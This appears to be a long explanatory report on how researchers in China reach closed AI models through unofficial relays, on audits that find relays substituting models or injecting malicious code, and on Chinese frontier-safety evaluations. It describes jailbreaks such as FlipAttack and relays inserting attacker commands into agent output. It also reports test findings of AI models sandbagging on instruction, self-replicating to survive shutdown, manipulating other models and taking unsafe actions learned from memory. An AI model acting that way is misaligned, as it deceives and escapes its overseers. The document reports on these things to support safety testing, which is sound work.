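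The blocks probably make monitoring worse, though it is unclear by how much. If Anthropic allowed users in China, many would presumably open accounts in their own names, and attackers would have fewer ordinary users to hide among. But the discount would still attract customers, as it does in California, and spies would still avoid using their real names.

Relays also hide the identity of safety researchers. Anthropic cannot tell a university's jailbreak tests from an attack if both come through the same relay, and it cannot ask the researchers what they are doing or give them permission. If it closes the account, it may also interrupt other customers who have done nothing wrong.

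### Who is actually deterred

Defenders of the blocks can reply that an imperfect barrier is still useful if it makes access difficult and risky enough that some people give up. The blocks have not raised the price of access, because relays charge less than Anthropic. But users face sudden suspensions, lost balances and exposed data, and they can't be sure which model is answering. Users also find ChatGPT easier to reach than Claude, which suggests that Anthropic's stricter enforcement makes a difference.

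Nobody has measured how many people the blocks put off. Journalists mostly interview users who have got around them, so their reports probably make the blocks look weaker than they are.

The blocks probably deter students and individual academics least, who need little money and nobody's approval and can try another account if one stops working. Spies and large-scale distillers are also hard to deter because they have the resources to keep replacing accounts. Large companies are more exposed once someone reports on them, as Ant's case shows.

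A laboratory that plans to publish has more reasons to stay away, though this is an inference, as no source describes a Chinese laboratory that abandoned a study because of the blocks:

- A paper on Claude normally has to state how its authors reached the model. An honest answer could amount to a public admission that they broke Anthropic's terms, which may be awkward for a university and more so for a Western co-author.
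- A university may refuse to reimburse payments to an unlicensed seller, and a state university has good reason to take the security ministry's warning seriously.
- Many small relays last only one to three months, according to 钛媒体, and a security team that checked a group of them after six months could no longer open over 70% of their sites. If a reviewer asks for another experiment half a year later, the relay will probably have gone.

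These pressures are weaker for work that never appears in the methods section, such as using Claude to write code. They are strongest for evaluations of Claude itself, the research that critics of the blocks most want to protect. If 钛媒体 is right that many researchers run evaluations through relays anyway, the blocks stop fewer of these studies than one would expect, but the results may come from a different model than the one named in the paper.

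## Can results obtained through unofficial access be trusted?

A researcher who tests GPT through a relay needs the answers to come from the model named in the paper, under the settings the researcher chose, but the relay controls both. Several teams have compared relays with official APIs, and between a quarter and a half of the endpoints they tested failed the comparison. Getting the wrong model is harder to notice in red-teaming than in programming, because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works, while a red-teamer is still trying to find out how the model behaves and can mistake another model's answer for a finding.

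In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in academic research. Most of them work at CISPA, a German information security research centre. They traced relays, which they call "shadow APIs", through published research code and then tested three closely.

### From research code to 187 papers

Zhang and colleagues found public code for 2,113 of the papers accepted in 2024 by two leading conferences, ICLR (machine learning) and ACL (language processing). Of these projects, 92 used a language model through an API. A researcher who uses a relay replaces OpenAI's web address in the code and leaves the model's name unchanged. They found this change in 21 of the 92 projects, or 23%.

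They then searched GitHub, where many researchers publish their code, for other projects that used the same relay addresses. When those projects contained new relay addresses, the team searched for these too, until no more appeared. They found 17 relay services and 187 papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences and journals. The team left out Azure, OpenRouter and software that forwards a user's own key.

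The count of 187 papers does not measure how common relays are. The figure of 21 out of 92 is a better guide, though the sample is small and comes from two conferences. Neither figure includes authors who published no code or who kept the relay's address in a private settings file. But a relay's address in the code does not prove that the authors obtained all their results through it.

Most of the authors worked at institutions in regions such as China, where providers restrict access to some closed models. These restrictions may have pushed researchers towards relays, but other explanations are possible. All but one of the 17 services accept Alipay or WeChat payments, so they would attract Chinese customers anyway. The ICLR and ACL authors submitted their papers before OpenAI's July 2024 block, when many API calls from China still went through. Some of them may have chosen relays for the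 price or because they had no foreign bank card.

A laboratory at a prestigious Chinese university runs one of the 17 services. The service ranked second by the popularity of the code that used it, and its catalogue lists the source of some models as unknown.

The prospect of publication therefore did not stop these researchers from using relays, and reviewers either did not notice or did not object. It is unclear how many of the papers are about safety. Zhang and colleagues withheld the titles to protect the authors, whom they have been contacting privately, so readers cannot check whether a particular jailbreak study is one of the papers.

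### Accuracy through three relays

The team tested three popular services, which they labelled A, E and H. They tried eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek through each service, for a total of 24 endpoints, but did not test Claude. They sent the same questions to the official APIs and averaged three runs.

Service E came close to the official results on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, with accuracy 2.64 percentage points lower on average. The average gap was 6.46 points for service H and 9.81 for service A. Some individual gaps were much larger. For example, Gemini-2.5-pro scored 40 points lower through A than through Google on AIME, a mathematics competition.

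On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% correctly through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three relays, a gap of about 47 percentage points. On a legal test, the same model scored 40 to 43 points lower through the relays than through the API.

Yet these endpoints passed the team's identity test, so the relays may well have been using the real Gemini-2.5-flash. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the relays turned off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. But it would be odd for three independent businesses to do this to almost exactly the same degree. They may have shared a supplier, or relays may have passed requests to Gemini in a technically different way. Whatever the cause, a researcher using these relays could have had the right model and still published badly wrong results.

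### What a wrong score does to a red-teaming paper

The team also tested how three of the models responded to harmful requests. They used 100 requests from the JailbreakBench collection and 50 from the AdvBench collection, each with four jailbreaks. A separate model scored how harmful the answers were, from 0 to 1.

One of the jailbreaks, FlipAttack, disguises a request by reversing its characters. Under this attack, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 on JailbreakBench through Google's API, but about 0.67 through the relays. On AdvBench, it scored 0.95 through the API and about 0.82 through the relays.

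A team that measured 0.67 would report that Gemini resists the attack better than it does. Google might then treat the flaw as less urgent. The same error could make a useless defence look effective. If the team took the official score of 0.90 from an earlier paper, added a safety instruction to the model and measured 0.67 through a relay, it would credit the instruction with an improvement that came entirely from the relay.

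Relays can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, so a researcher could report a weakness to OpenAI that the company would be unable to reproduce. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that relays can hide harm. Under a jailbreak that encodes the request, GPT-5-mini's score rose from 0.02 to 0.04 on JailbreakBench and from 0.01 to 0.05 on AdvBench when accessed through service A. These differences are tiny, since with 50 requests a rise of 0.04 is equivalent to two fully harmful answers.

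Comparisons within a single study may be more reliable. If a team tests two jailbreaks through the same relay, and the relay treats all requests alike, the stronger jailbreak will probably still score higher, though the absolute scores would remain unreliable.

### Fingerprinting a model

To look for model substitution, where a relay serves a different model from the one the customer paid for, Zhang and colleagues used a fingerprinting tool called LLMmap. It works roughly as follows:

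1. The auditor sends a fixed set of questions to many known models and records their answers. The library in this study had 60 models.
2. The tool learns to represent a model's answers as a point in space, so that answers from the same model lie close together.
3. The auditor sends the same questions to the relay and finds the known model whose point is nearest.
4. If the nearest model is not the one the relay claims to serve, the endpoint fails.

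Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed (45.83%). Another three matched the right model but were unusually far from it. The failures were:

| Claimed model | Service | Nearest match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | A and E | Gemini-2.5-flash |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | DeepSeek-V3-0324 |
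| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek-Chat |

Not all of these mismatches look like fraud. Four endpoints matched a more expensive model than the customer had ordered: GPT-4o-mini through A, GPT-5-mini through H, and Gemini-2.0-flash through A and E. A relay trying to cheat would normally substitute a cheaper one. These relays may have sent requests for several similar models to whichever one was available. A researcher would still attribute one model's behaviour to another.

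The GPT-5 result is also hard to take literally. GLM-4-9B is a small open-weight model that should score far below GPT-5 on competition mathematics, but the two suspect endpoints scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5. LLMmap can identify only models in its library, so the relays may have used a stronger model that was not in it, or GPT-5 with changed settings.

The evidence that service H replaced GPT-4o-mini with another model is stronger, because its mathematics score also fell sharply. Zhang and colleagues tested the apparent substitute, Qwen2.5-7B, separately. It scored 3.33% on the mathematics test, compared with 14.44% for the official GPT-4o-mini. On the science test the two were almost equal, at 42.93% and 44.61%. A researcher who checked the relay with science questions alone would probably not have noticed the substitution.

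Four of the 11 failures involved DeepSeek models, which are freely available in China, so regional blocks can't be the only cause of substitution. Relays also have a commercial reason to cut costs, and they would still have that reason if OpenAI and Anthropic opened their services to China.

### Comparing distributions of answers

A second approach tests whether two endpoints give the same range of answers, without trying to name the model. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a simple version in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly asking a model to pick from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, and which options they pick most differs between models.

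For example, suppose the official model picks the number 7 in 60 out of 100 attempts, while the relay picks it in 35 out of 100. If both were the same model, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. Miao and colleagues combine the results of five such questions. An audit takes 250 requests, and it cost less than five cents for each of the four models whose costs they calculated.

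Zhang and colleagues used an older method, Model Equality Testing, which compares longer answers. It measures how much the official and relay texts differ, then shuffles the texts between the two groups many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a difference as large as the real one, the endpoint fails. The relays failed 40 of 66 comparisons, including 13 of the 18 that used harmful requests.

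Miao and colleagues found that even minor changes in settings could make some genuine models fail their test, so a failure does not prove that a relay substituted another model. A customer needs to rule out such changes before accusing a relay of fraud. The cause matters less to a safety researcher, because a hidden instruction can change how often even a genuine model refuses.

The test can also miss large differences. Gemini-2.5-pro passed it on the mathematics questions through all three relays, even though its accuracy through relay A was 40 points lower.

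### How much a passed test is worth

Zhang and colleagues set up six endpoints of their own to measure how often the two tests make mistakes. Three served the model they claimed to serve, and the other three a substitute.

| Test | Substitutes that passed | Honest endpoints that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting (LLMmap) | 5% | 3% |
| Distribution test | 18.67% | 4.67% |

The reliability of a pass also depends on how common substitution is. Suppose that half of 1,000 relay endpoints serve a substitute model. The fingerprint test would pass 25 of the 500 substitutes and 485 of the 500 honest endpoints, so 25 of its 510 passes, or about 5%, would be false. The distribution test would pass about 93 substitutes and 477 honest endpoints, so about 16% of its passes would be false.

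If a share *s* of endpoints substitute a different model, and a test misses a share *m* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of genuine endpoints, then an endpoint that passes has a *sm* / (*sm* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *f*)) chance of being a substitute.

If the two tests made their mistakes independently, only about 1% of the endpoints that passed both would be serving a substitute model. Their mistakes probably aren't independent, because a substitute that closely resembles the original is more likely to pass both.

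False alarms matter more when substitution is rare. If only 10% of the 1,000 endpoints substituted another model, the fingerprint test would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 27, so more than a fifth of its flags would be wrong.

The real error rates may be worse than the table suggests. The three test substitutes copied patterns the team had already found, and all were in the fingerprint library, but a real relay could use a model outside it. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) rated LLMmap as inadequate on both accuracy and robustness to changed settings, and the distribution test as accurate but not robust. They were presenting a rival method, so they had some interest in faulting the older ones.

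Fang and colleagues' method relies on obscure facts. Near the limits of its knowledge, a model may repeatedly give the same wrong answer, which other models are less likely to give. In trials with 16 known endpoints, the method caught all 155 substitutions that a relay might plausibly make to save money or trouble, and raised no false alarms in 16 checks. The researchers then tested 28 endpoints on six commercial platforms and flagged seven.

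All of these methods need trustworthy answers from the official model, so a researcher in China with no official access has nothing to compare the relay with. Miao and colleagues show that auditors can store the official answers and reuse them, so a colleague in a supported country could collect them once and share them. However, the stored answers could go out of date whenever the provider updated the model. Fang and colleagues, whose universities are in Hong Kong and mainland China, took their reference answers from OpenRouter, so their results depend on OpenRouter serving the right models.

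### Tests of newer models

Zhang and colleagues ran their tests between September and December 2025, and providers have since replaced many of the models they tested. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), at Queen's University in Canada, tested more recent ones in *What the Middleman Delivers*. They examined 20 relays that sold OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or both. They chose questions that the official models usually answered correctly and cheaper models often missed, and asked each question five times.

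Nine of the 20 relays differed from the official service on at least one model. In the worst case, a relay's "Claude Opus 5" answered 41% of the questions correctly, while the official model answered all of them correctly.

| Study | What it tested | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, fingerprint test | 24 endpoints from 3 services | 11 (46%) |
| Fang and colleagues | 28 endpoints from 6 platforms | 7 (25%) |
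| Wu and colleagues, first round | 36 combinations of relay and model from 20 relays | 14 (39%) |

The studies used different tests and non-random samples of relays, so their figures cannot be averaged into a rate for the whole market. Wu and colleagues sent all their requests from the United States. They mostly selected relays with English websites that accepted credit cards or PayPal, which excluded many that serve customers in China.

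Still, their results show several ways a relay could distort a safety study. One relay's version of Claude Opus 5 refused harmless questions in 29 of 135 attempts, while the official version refused once. A researcher studying refusals through that relay would have attributed the extra refusals to Claude. Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. The relays may have been adding long hidden instructions, or they may have been changing the token count.

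The results were not stable either. Wu and colleagues retested 35 of the combinations 11 to 18 days later. Nine were flagged both times, five only the first time and two only the second. Some of these changes were small enough to be due to chance. But one relay that had matched the official GPT-6 Astra began to return some answers stating that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded. It answered the same questions correctly at other times, which suggests that some requests were going to an older model.

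Such partial substitution is hard to detect. Wu and colleagues simulated a relay that replaced some of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same family. Their test detected the substitution only 4% of the time when a quarter of the answers came from Luna, 78% of the time when half did, and every time when all did. A dishonest relay could also try to recognise test questions and send only those to the real model.

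### Does a higher price buy the real model?

Zhang and colleagues found that price did not predict how far an endpoint's accuracy fell below the official level (p = 0.49). They conclude that customers cannot protect themselves by paying more. This is a strong conclusion to draw from 24 endpoints at three services. Most of the endpoints cost between 57% and 109% of the official price, and none was close to the 10% that relays in China usually charge, so the result is weak evidence about the cheapest relays.

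Wu and colleagues flagged seven of the ten cheaper relays, but only two of the ten that charged the official price or more. A difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so it is at most weak evidence that price matters. Together, the two studies suggest that very cheap access deserves extra suspicion, but expensive relays still need testing.

### Relays that insert malicious code

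Some relays go further and alter what a model tells a computer to do. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid relays and 400 free ones. The lead author is the Santa Barbara doctoral student who had used relays for convenience. Most of the relays came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, according to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a detailed account of the study.

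The researchers connected an AI agent, a program that lets a model carry out tasks on a computer, to each relay. They gave it programming jobs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where malicious code could do no real damage, and ran every command the relay returned. Nine relays, one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code by replacing a command or software package from the model with one that an attacker controlled.

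The team also let the relays see Amazon cloud credentials planted as bait, and seventeen free relays used them. Another relay emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet. China Newsweek reported a loss of $500,000, but *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* says the study's appendix put it at less than $50. The lower figure is far more plausible for a wallet planted as bait.

About 2% of the relays inserted code, so most customers would not encounter this. Wu and colleagues found no confirmed case in 3,332 responses. But their requests were simpler and they did not let an agent run the commands, so they could have missed relays that attack only under certain conditions.

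Liu and colleagues found two relays of this kind. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests, so a researcher who tested it with a few dozen questions would have found nothing wrong. The other acted only when the agent could run commands without asking permission and the project used the programming language Rust or Go.

An attacker could take over a safety laboratory's computers or steal its data, but could also distort its results. Many safety studies now examine whether agents take harmful actions. If the relay inserted a command to download malicious software and the agent ran it, a researcher would naturally but wrongly record the download as the model's behaviour. None of these studies reports a case where this happened.

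Even an honest relay may not be safe. It may buy access from another relay, and the customer sees only the first, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*. Every relay in the chain can read and change the messages. Liu and colleagues propose that model providers digitally sign their responses so that customers can check whether anyone altered them. They found no major provider that did this.

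### Checking and disclosing endpoints

Zhang and colleagues recommend using the official API wherever possible. For researchers who cannot, they propose four checks before a study begins:

1. Send at least 24 fingerprint questions. The endpoint fails if the nearest match is the wrong model, or if its distance from the right one is more than 1.25 times the official endpoint's.
2. Run the distribution test against official answers.
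3. Run a benchmark in at least three separate sessions, and look for unusually large changes in accuracy or response time.
4. Check whether the operator is a registered business with a known legal identity.

Researchers should avoid any endpoint that fails one of these checks. If an endpoint passes them all, they should repeat a few of the fingerprint questions every day or every few thousand requests. Their paper should give the endpoint's full address, the claimed model version, the date, the price and the test results. They should also publish the raw answers so that others can re-examine them.

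This would catch many of the problems in the audit. But the benchmark check only detects changes between sessions, so Gemini-2.5-flash could have passed with a steady 37% on MedQA. Researchers would also need to compare the model's accuracy with the official score, as Zhang and colleagues did. The 24 fingerprint questions would not expose the relay that waited for 50 requests before inserting code.

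The fourth check would rule out nearly every relay in the study, because 15 of the 17 services were run by individuals who provided no verifiable information about themselves. Registration also doesn't reliably indicate quality. Service H, the only one with a verified Chinese internet registration, failed four of its eight fingerprint tests, while Service E, which an unregistered individual runs, failed two.

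Some relays now display verification badges for their models, and independent websites offer to test endpoints. These websites could help researchers find problems, but a relay's own badge has little value, especially if the relay can change models the next day.

Disclosure is probably the easiest part to adopt, since it requires no official access. It would let readers treat the results with suitable caution, but researchers would have to admit breaching the provider's terms. Zhang and colleagues try to make this easier by treating the use of relays as a gap in research norms rather than as misconduct in itself, though providers may disagree.

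Four of the 17 services had already closed when the team wrote its paper. Nobody can now test their endpoints, so the records authors kept at the time may be the only way to judge results obtained through those services.

Zhang and colleagues also asked conferences to tell reviewers that an undisclosed or unverified relay makes a study harder to reproduce. No major conference appears to have adopted such a rule. ICLR asked authors in 2026 to disclose how they used language models in writing and research. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, told authors in 2025 to describe language models clearly if they were part of the method. ICML's *LLM Policy* for 2026 sets rules for reviewers who use language models. These policies mainly address AI as an assistant, and an author could apparently comply by naming GPT-5 without saying which service handled the requests. The existing NeurIPS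 submission checklist would be a natural place to ask.

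## What evaluators in China can still test

Institutions in China have kept testing GPT, Claude and Gemini despite the blocks, and have sometimes published results within about ten weeks of a model's release. The best evidence of this comes from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. As far as the public record shows, both test models only after their release. Several British and American evaluators also test models before release, and at least one has studied models that companies use internally.

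### Which models they have tested

Chinese groups were testing American models before OpenAI's block. *The State of AI Safety in China*, a survey Concordia AI published in May 2024, two months before the block, describes a study in which researchers at Tsinghua University and the company RealAI attacked Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V with manipulated images. Over the previous six months, Concordia had counted nearly 15 papers a month on frontier model safety that had substantial Chinese contributions, up from a monthly average of six before that. Eleven groups, most of them at universities, wrote a large share of these papers.

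The most detailed evaluations since then are two reports from Shanghai AI Laboratory. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested 18 models, including five closed American ones. Liu, Yu and colleagues published version 1.5 under the same title in February 2026, with newer models. Concordia launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in 2025 to track models from 15 developers around the world.

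| Evaluation | Closed American models | End of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025 | GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 July 2025 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, version 1.5 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 | 31 January 2026 |
| Concordia, first report | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Third-quarter 2025 edition |

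The version numbers give a rough idea of the delay. The newest American model in the 2025 report was a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash dated 20 May, 51 days before testing ended. In version 1.5 it was GPT-5.2, dated 11 December 2025, also 51 days before testing ended. Some other models were much older, such as the version of GPT-4o in the 2025 report, which dated from the previous November.

The laboratory often chose a developer's cheaper models. In 2025 it tested OpenAI's o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the same companies had released o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Restricted access could explain this, but so could cost, since an agent test can require hundreds of requests for a single task.

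Both organisations tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025, a few weeks after introducing its ownership rule. Neither that rule nor the older ban on use from China prevented these tests.

### How they got access

Liu, Yu and colleagues list each model's name and developer, but do not say which endpoints they used or how they accessed the closed models. For GPT-5.2, the laboratory could have used Azure if Microsoft accepted it as an enterprise customer. Anthropic's published rules allow no ordinary access to Claude from Shanghai, but the company could have made a private exception, or a colleague abroad could have run the tests. The laboratory could also have used a relay, in which case some results might come from a different model than the one named.

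Some results did not require new access. For the general capability scores in its 2025 report, the laboratory reused available figures from OpenCompass, a public leaderboard, and ran its own tests to fill the gaps.

The laboratory also uses American models as research tools. In version 1.5, it used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether other models' actions were safe, and GPT-4o to help write training data for a defence against manipulation. If the blocks worked perfectly, they would also disrupt some of the laboratory's research on Chinese models.

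### The 2025 results from Shanghai

The laboratory tested for seven kinds of risk: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between agents. For each risk it defined a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" beyond which the risk is intolerable. A model that crosses the red line should not be developed or deployed further until its developer reduces the risk.

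No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most models, both American and Chinese, were in the yellow zone for manipulation. The laboratory could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

American models led on some of the capability tests that matter for these risks. On GAIA, which tests how well an agent completes multi-step tasks, o4-mini scored 61.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 60.0, while the best Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 50.3.

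The laboratory also tested sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. It told models to aim for a particular score on a general knowledge exam and measured how well they complied. Several closed models were particularly good at this, and all the closed models in that report were American. The result shows that these models can hide their abilities when told to, not that they do so on their own initiative.

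### Hacking and malicious code in version 1.5

Liu, Yu and colleagues tested agents' hacking ability with PACEbench, a set of 32 tasks in which the agent must break into one or more web servers. Seventeen tasks involve a single vulnerable machine. The others add harmless machines as distractions, require the agent to move from one machine to the next, or put a firewall in the way. An agent gets five attempts at each task, and its overall score ranges from 0 to 1.

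Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 0.335, followed by GPT-5.2 at 0.280. The best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-max, scored 0.190, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 0.161. No model completed the longest attack.

The report's text states that no model got past a firewall, but its results table shows Claude, GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model MiniMax-M2.1 each completing one of the three firewall tasks. If the text is right, each model's score should be about 0.067 points lower (0.2 × ⅓). Claude and GPT-5.2 would still rank first and second, with about 0.27 and 0.21, but MiniMax-M2.1 would fall from 0.153 to about 0.086.

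The text also lists ByteDance's Seed-OSS as the lowest scorer, at 0.075, but the table lists Grok 4 at 0.012. Grok solved only about one of the 17 simplest tasks, which is surprisingly few for a leading model. It may have refused the tasks or worked badly with the agent software, or there may have been a problem with the connection. Readers cannot tell which without knowing the endpoint and seeing the raw answers.

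The clearest difference between American and Chinese models came from an experiment in which agents searched GitHub for software to complete a task and found projects where the researchers had hidden malicious code. The researchers ran 371 cases and counted how often each agent went ahead, then repeated the test with a warning that downloaded code might be unsafe.

| Model | Went ahead, no warning | Went ahead, with warning |
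|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86% | 3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 21% |
| GLM-4.7 | 93% | 60% |
| Qwen3-max | 94% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 82% | 66% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 70% |
| Doubao-seed-1.8 | 88% | 83% |
| Kimi K2 | 88% | 87% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 89% | 89% |

Without the warning, all the models did badly. The warning made a very large difference to three of the four American models, but a much smaller one to the fourth, Grok, and to the six Chinese models. A Google model judged the results, but favouritism is unlikely to explain Gemini's score, because Gemini had the worst score without the warning.

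### Memory and manipulation

Another experiment tested whether an agent learns bad habits from its own past successes. The researchers gave each agent a record of earlier actions and the feedback on them, then a new request. In customer service, for example, an agent might learn that unauthorised refunds earn good ratings. The experiment covered 40 cases across sales, customer service, medicine and finance.

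Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved safely in all 40 cases. All ten other models became less safe with these memories. GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0% to 100% in customer service, although it gave no unsafe answers in finance. The sample is small, so a model that failed 7% of the time would still pass all 40 cases about one time in 18.

Claude's result is also indirect evidence that the laboratory reached the real model, at least in this experiment. If a relay had secretly substituted one of the other ten models, the result would probably have been more like theirs. The relay could still have substituted a model outside the study, such as an older Claude.

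The difference between American and Chinese models was less clear on manipulation. In one test, each model tried to influence how another model voted. ByteDance's Doubao succeeded most often, 94% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 93% of the time. GPT-5.2 succeeded least often, at 65%, but MiniMax (68%) and Kimi (71%) also succeeded less often than Claude (77%).

### Experiments without current closed models

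Version 1.5 covers the latest American models in some experiments but not in others:

| Experiment | Closed American models |
|---|---|
| Hacking, manipulation, memory and malicious code | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 |
| Self-replication | GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Fine-tuning on flawed data | None |
| Agents on a social network | None |

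The fine-tuning experiment tested whether a little bad training data can make a model generally dishonest. The researchers trained four open-weight models on clean data mixed with incorrect medical answers. When only 1% of the data was bad, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B was dishonest about 30 percentage points more often on an honesty test. One of the four was Google's Gemma 3, so researchers in China can do this kind of work on an American model if its developer publishes the weights.

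In the social network experiment, the researchers let agents use Moltbook, a site where AI agents post and comment, for 48 hours. They then tested whether the agents' changes to their own instructions had made them easier to attack. They used only open-weight models and wrote that "practical constraints" had kept them from studying leading closed ones. This is the only gap in the report that might be due to restricted access, but they did not explain the constraints. The reason could also have been cost or the risk that a provider would suspend the account partway through.

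The self-replication test used the same models as the 2025 report, so its newest American model was about nine months old when version 1.5 appeared. Each agent ran a service on a group of computers while another process kept shutting down copies of it. The agent succeeded if it set up a separate copy that would survive. Without extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in 70% of attempts, compared with 50% for DeepSeek-V3 and 20% for GPT-4o.

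The researchers had told the agents to keep the service running, so these results are less alarming than they sound. The test is also more limited for closed models. Claude's weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so an agent running on Claude can copy only the software around the model, and the copy would still need Anthropic to answer its requests.

### Concordia's monitoring platform

Concordia's platform follows models over time in four areas: hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It scores each model's capability and safety on existing public tests and tracks a risk index for each area.

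In its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, Concordia found that the highest risk index among all models had risen in a year by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for hacking and 17% for chemical risks. The risk indices of GPT and Claude models stayed low in all four areas. DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models became riskier and then improved in every area except loss of control. Risk rose most sharply for the American model Grok in loss of control and for Tencent's Hunyuan in biological risks.

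Concordia also tested models against 31 jailbreaking methods and gave more resistant models higher scores. About 40% of models scored above 80, but only the GPT and Claude families always did. Concordia does not mention a gap caused by access restrictions in any of the report's ten headline findings.

Other evaluators have reached similar conclusions about jailbreaks. Intelligibberish's *The Safety Tests Frontier AI Actually Fails* (2026) reports that in ForesightSafety-Bench, a set of safety tests, jailbreaks almost never worked on Claude but succeeded more than 30% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the American non-profit FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four newer models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for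 either below an estimated cost of $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed.

The agreement suggests that Concordia had enough access to rank the models roughly correctly. It is also evidence against the worry that a Chinese evaluator would favour Chinese models, since Concordia rated two American companies as the safest.

Concordia continued the series with a report for the first quarter of 2026, which found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform in Shanghai on 19 July 2026. In August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Neither headline separates American models from Chinese ones. The new version may also calculate the index differently, so the rise is hard to compare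 with the 2025 figures.

### Smaller teams

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia may not be typical. A large state-backed laboratory can afford thousands of requests and may get a corporate account or help from abroad more easily than a small university group can. No published survey seems to record which closed models China-only red teams test, how old those models are or how many teams name their endpoints. The closest evidence is the relay audit by Zhang and colleagues, which did not separate safety research from other work.

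### Can open-weight models stand in for closed ones?

Researchers who cannot access Claude or GPT can test an open-weight model instead and hope the results carry over. They can check this against Version 1.5, because the laboratory ran the same experiments on both kinds of model.

Without a warning, four open-weight Chinese models (GLM, Kimi, MiniMax and Seed-OSS) went ahead in 88% of cases on average in the malicious code experiment. This is a good guide to the rates for GPT-5.2 (84%) and Claude (86%). With the warning, the four still went ahead 75% of the time, while Claude's rate fell to 3% and GPT-5.2's to 21%. A team that tested only the Chinese models would therefore have concluded that warnings help very little.

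The memory experiment shows the same problem. In customer service, the five open-weight models gave unsafe answers in 90–100% of cases. Their results were a good guide to GPT-5.2, which gave unsafe answers in 100% of cases, but not to Claude, which gave none.

Open-weight models therefore seem more useful for finding a weakness than for measuring how serious it is in a particular closed model or testing whether a defence works there. This matters most for red-teaming, where a developer needs to know whether its own model has the flaw. But two experiments are limited evidence, and open-weight models may be better substitutes in other kinds of research. Concordia found that open-weight models were broadly similar to closed models in capability and safety, although they did notably worse on biological safety and the most capable models were mostly closed.

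### The ladder of access

A researcher with a valid API key still sees less of a model than some outside evaluators do. There are roughly four levels of access, and each can reveal something that the level below does not.

With public access, the researcher tests the released model with all its safeguards. This is the right way to find out what an ordinary user can make the model do, but it can understate what the model is capable of. Suppose a model could complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks, but its safeguards block two-thirds of those. The researcher would measure 20%, while an attacker with a good jailbreak might reach the full 60%.

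When Claude Fable 5 was released, it passed flagged questions to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so an outside test of Fable 5's hacking or biology skills could have partly measured Opus 4.8.

Access without filters means the developer turns off some safeguards so that evaluators can measure the model's underlying abilities. The developer may also show them the model's full reasoning, which helps them judge whether a harmful action was deliberate. The public usually sees at most a summary of that reasoning.

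**Pre-release access** lets evaluators find problems while the developer can still delay the release or add safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the outside organisations that tested one developer's models at this stage. They include METR, an American non-profit; Apollo Research, which looks for covert and deceptive behaviour; the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI); and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both government bodies tested the models' hacking, biological and chemical abilities, as well as their safeguards.

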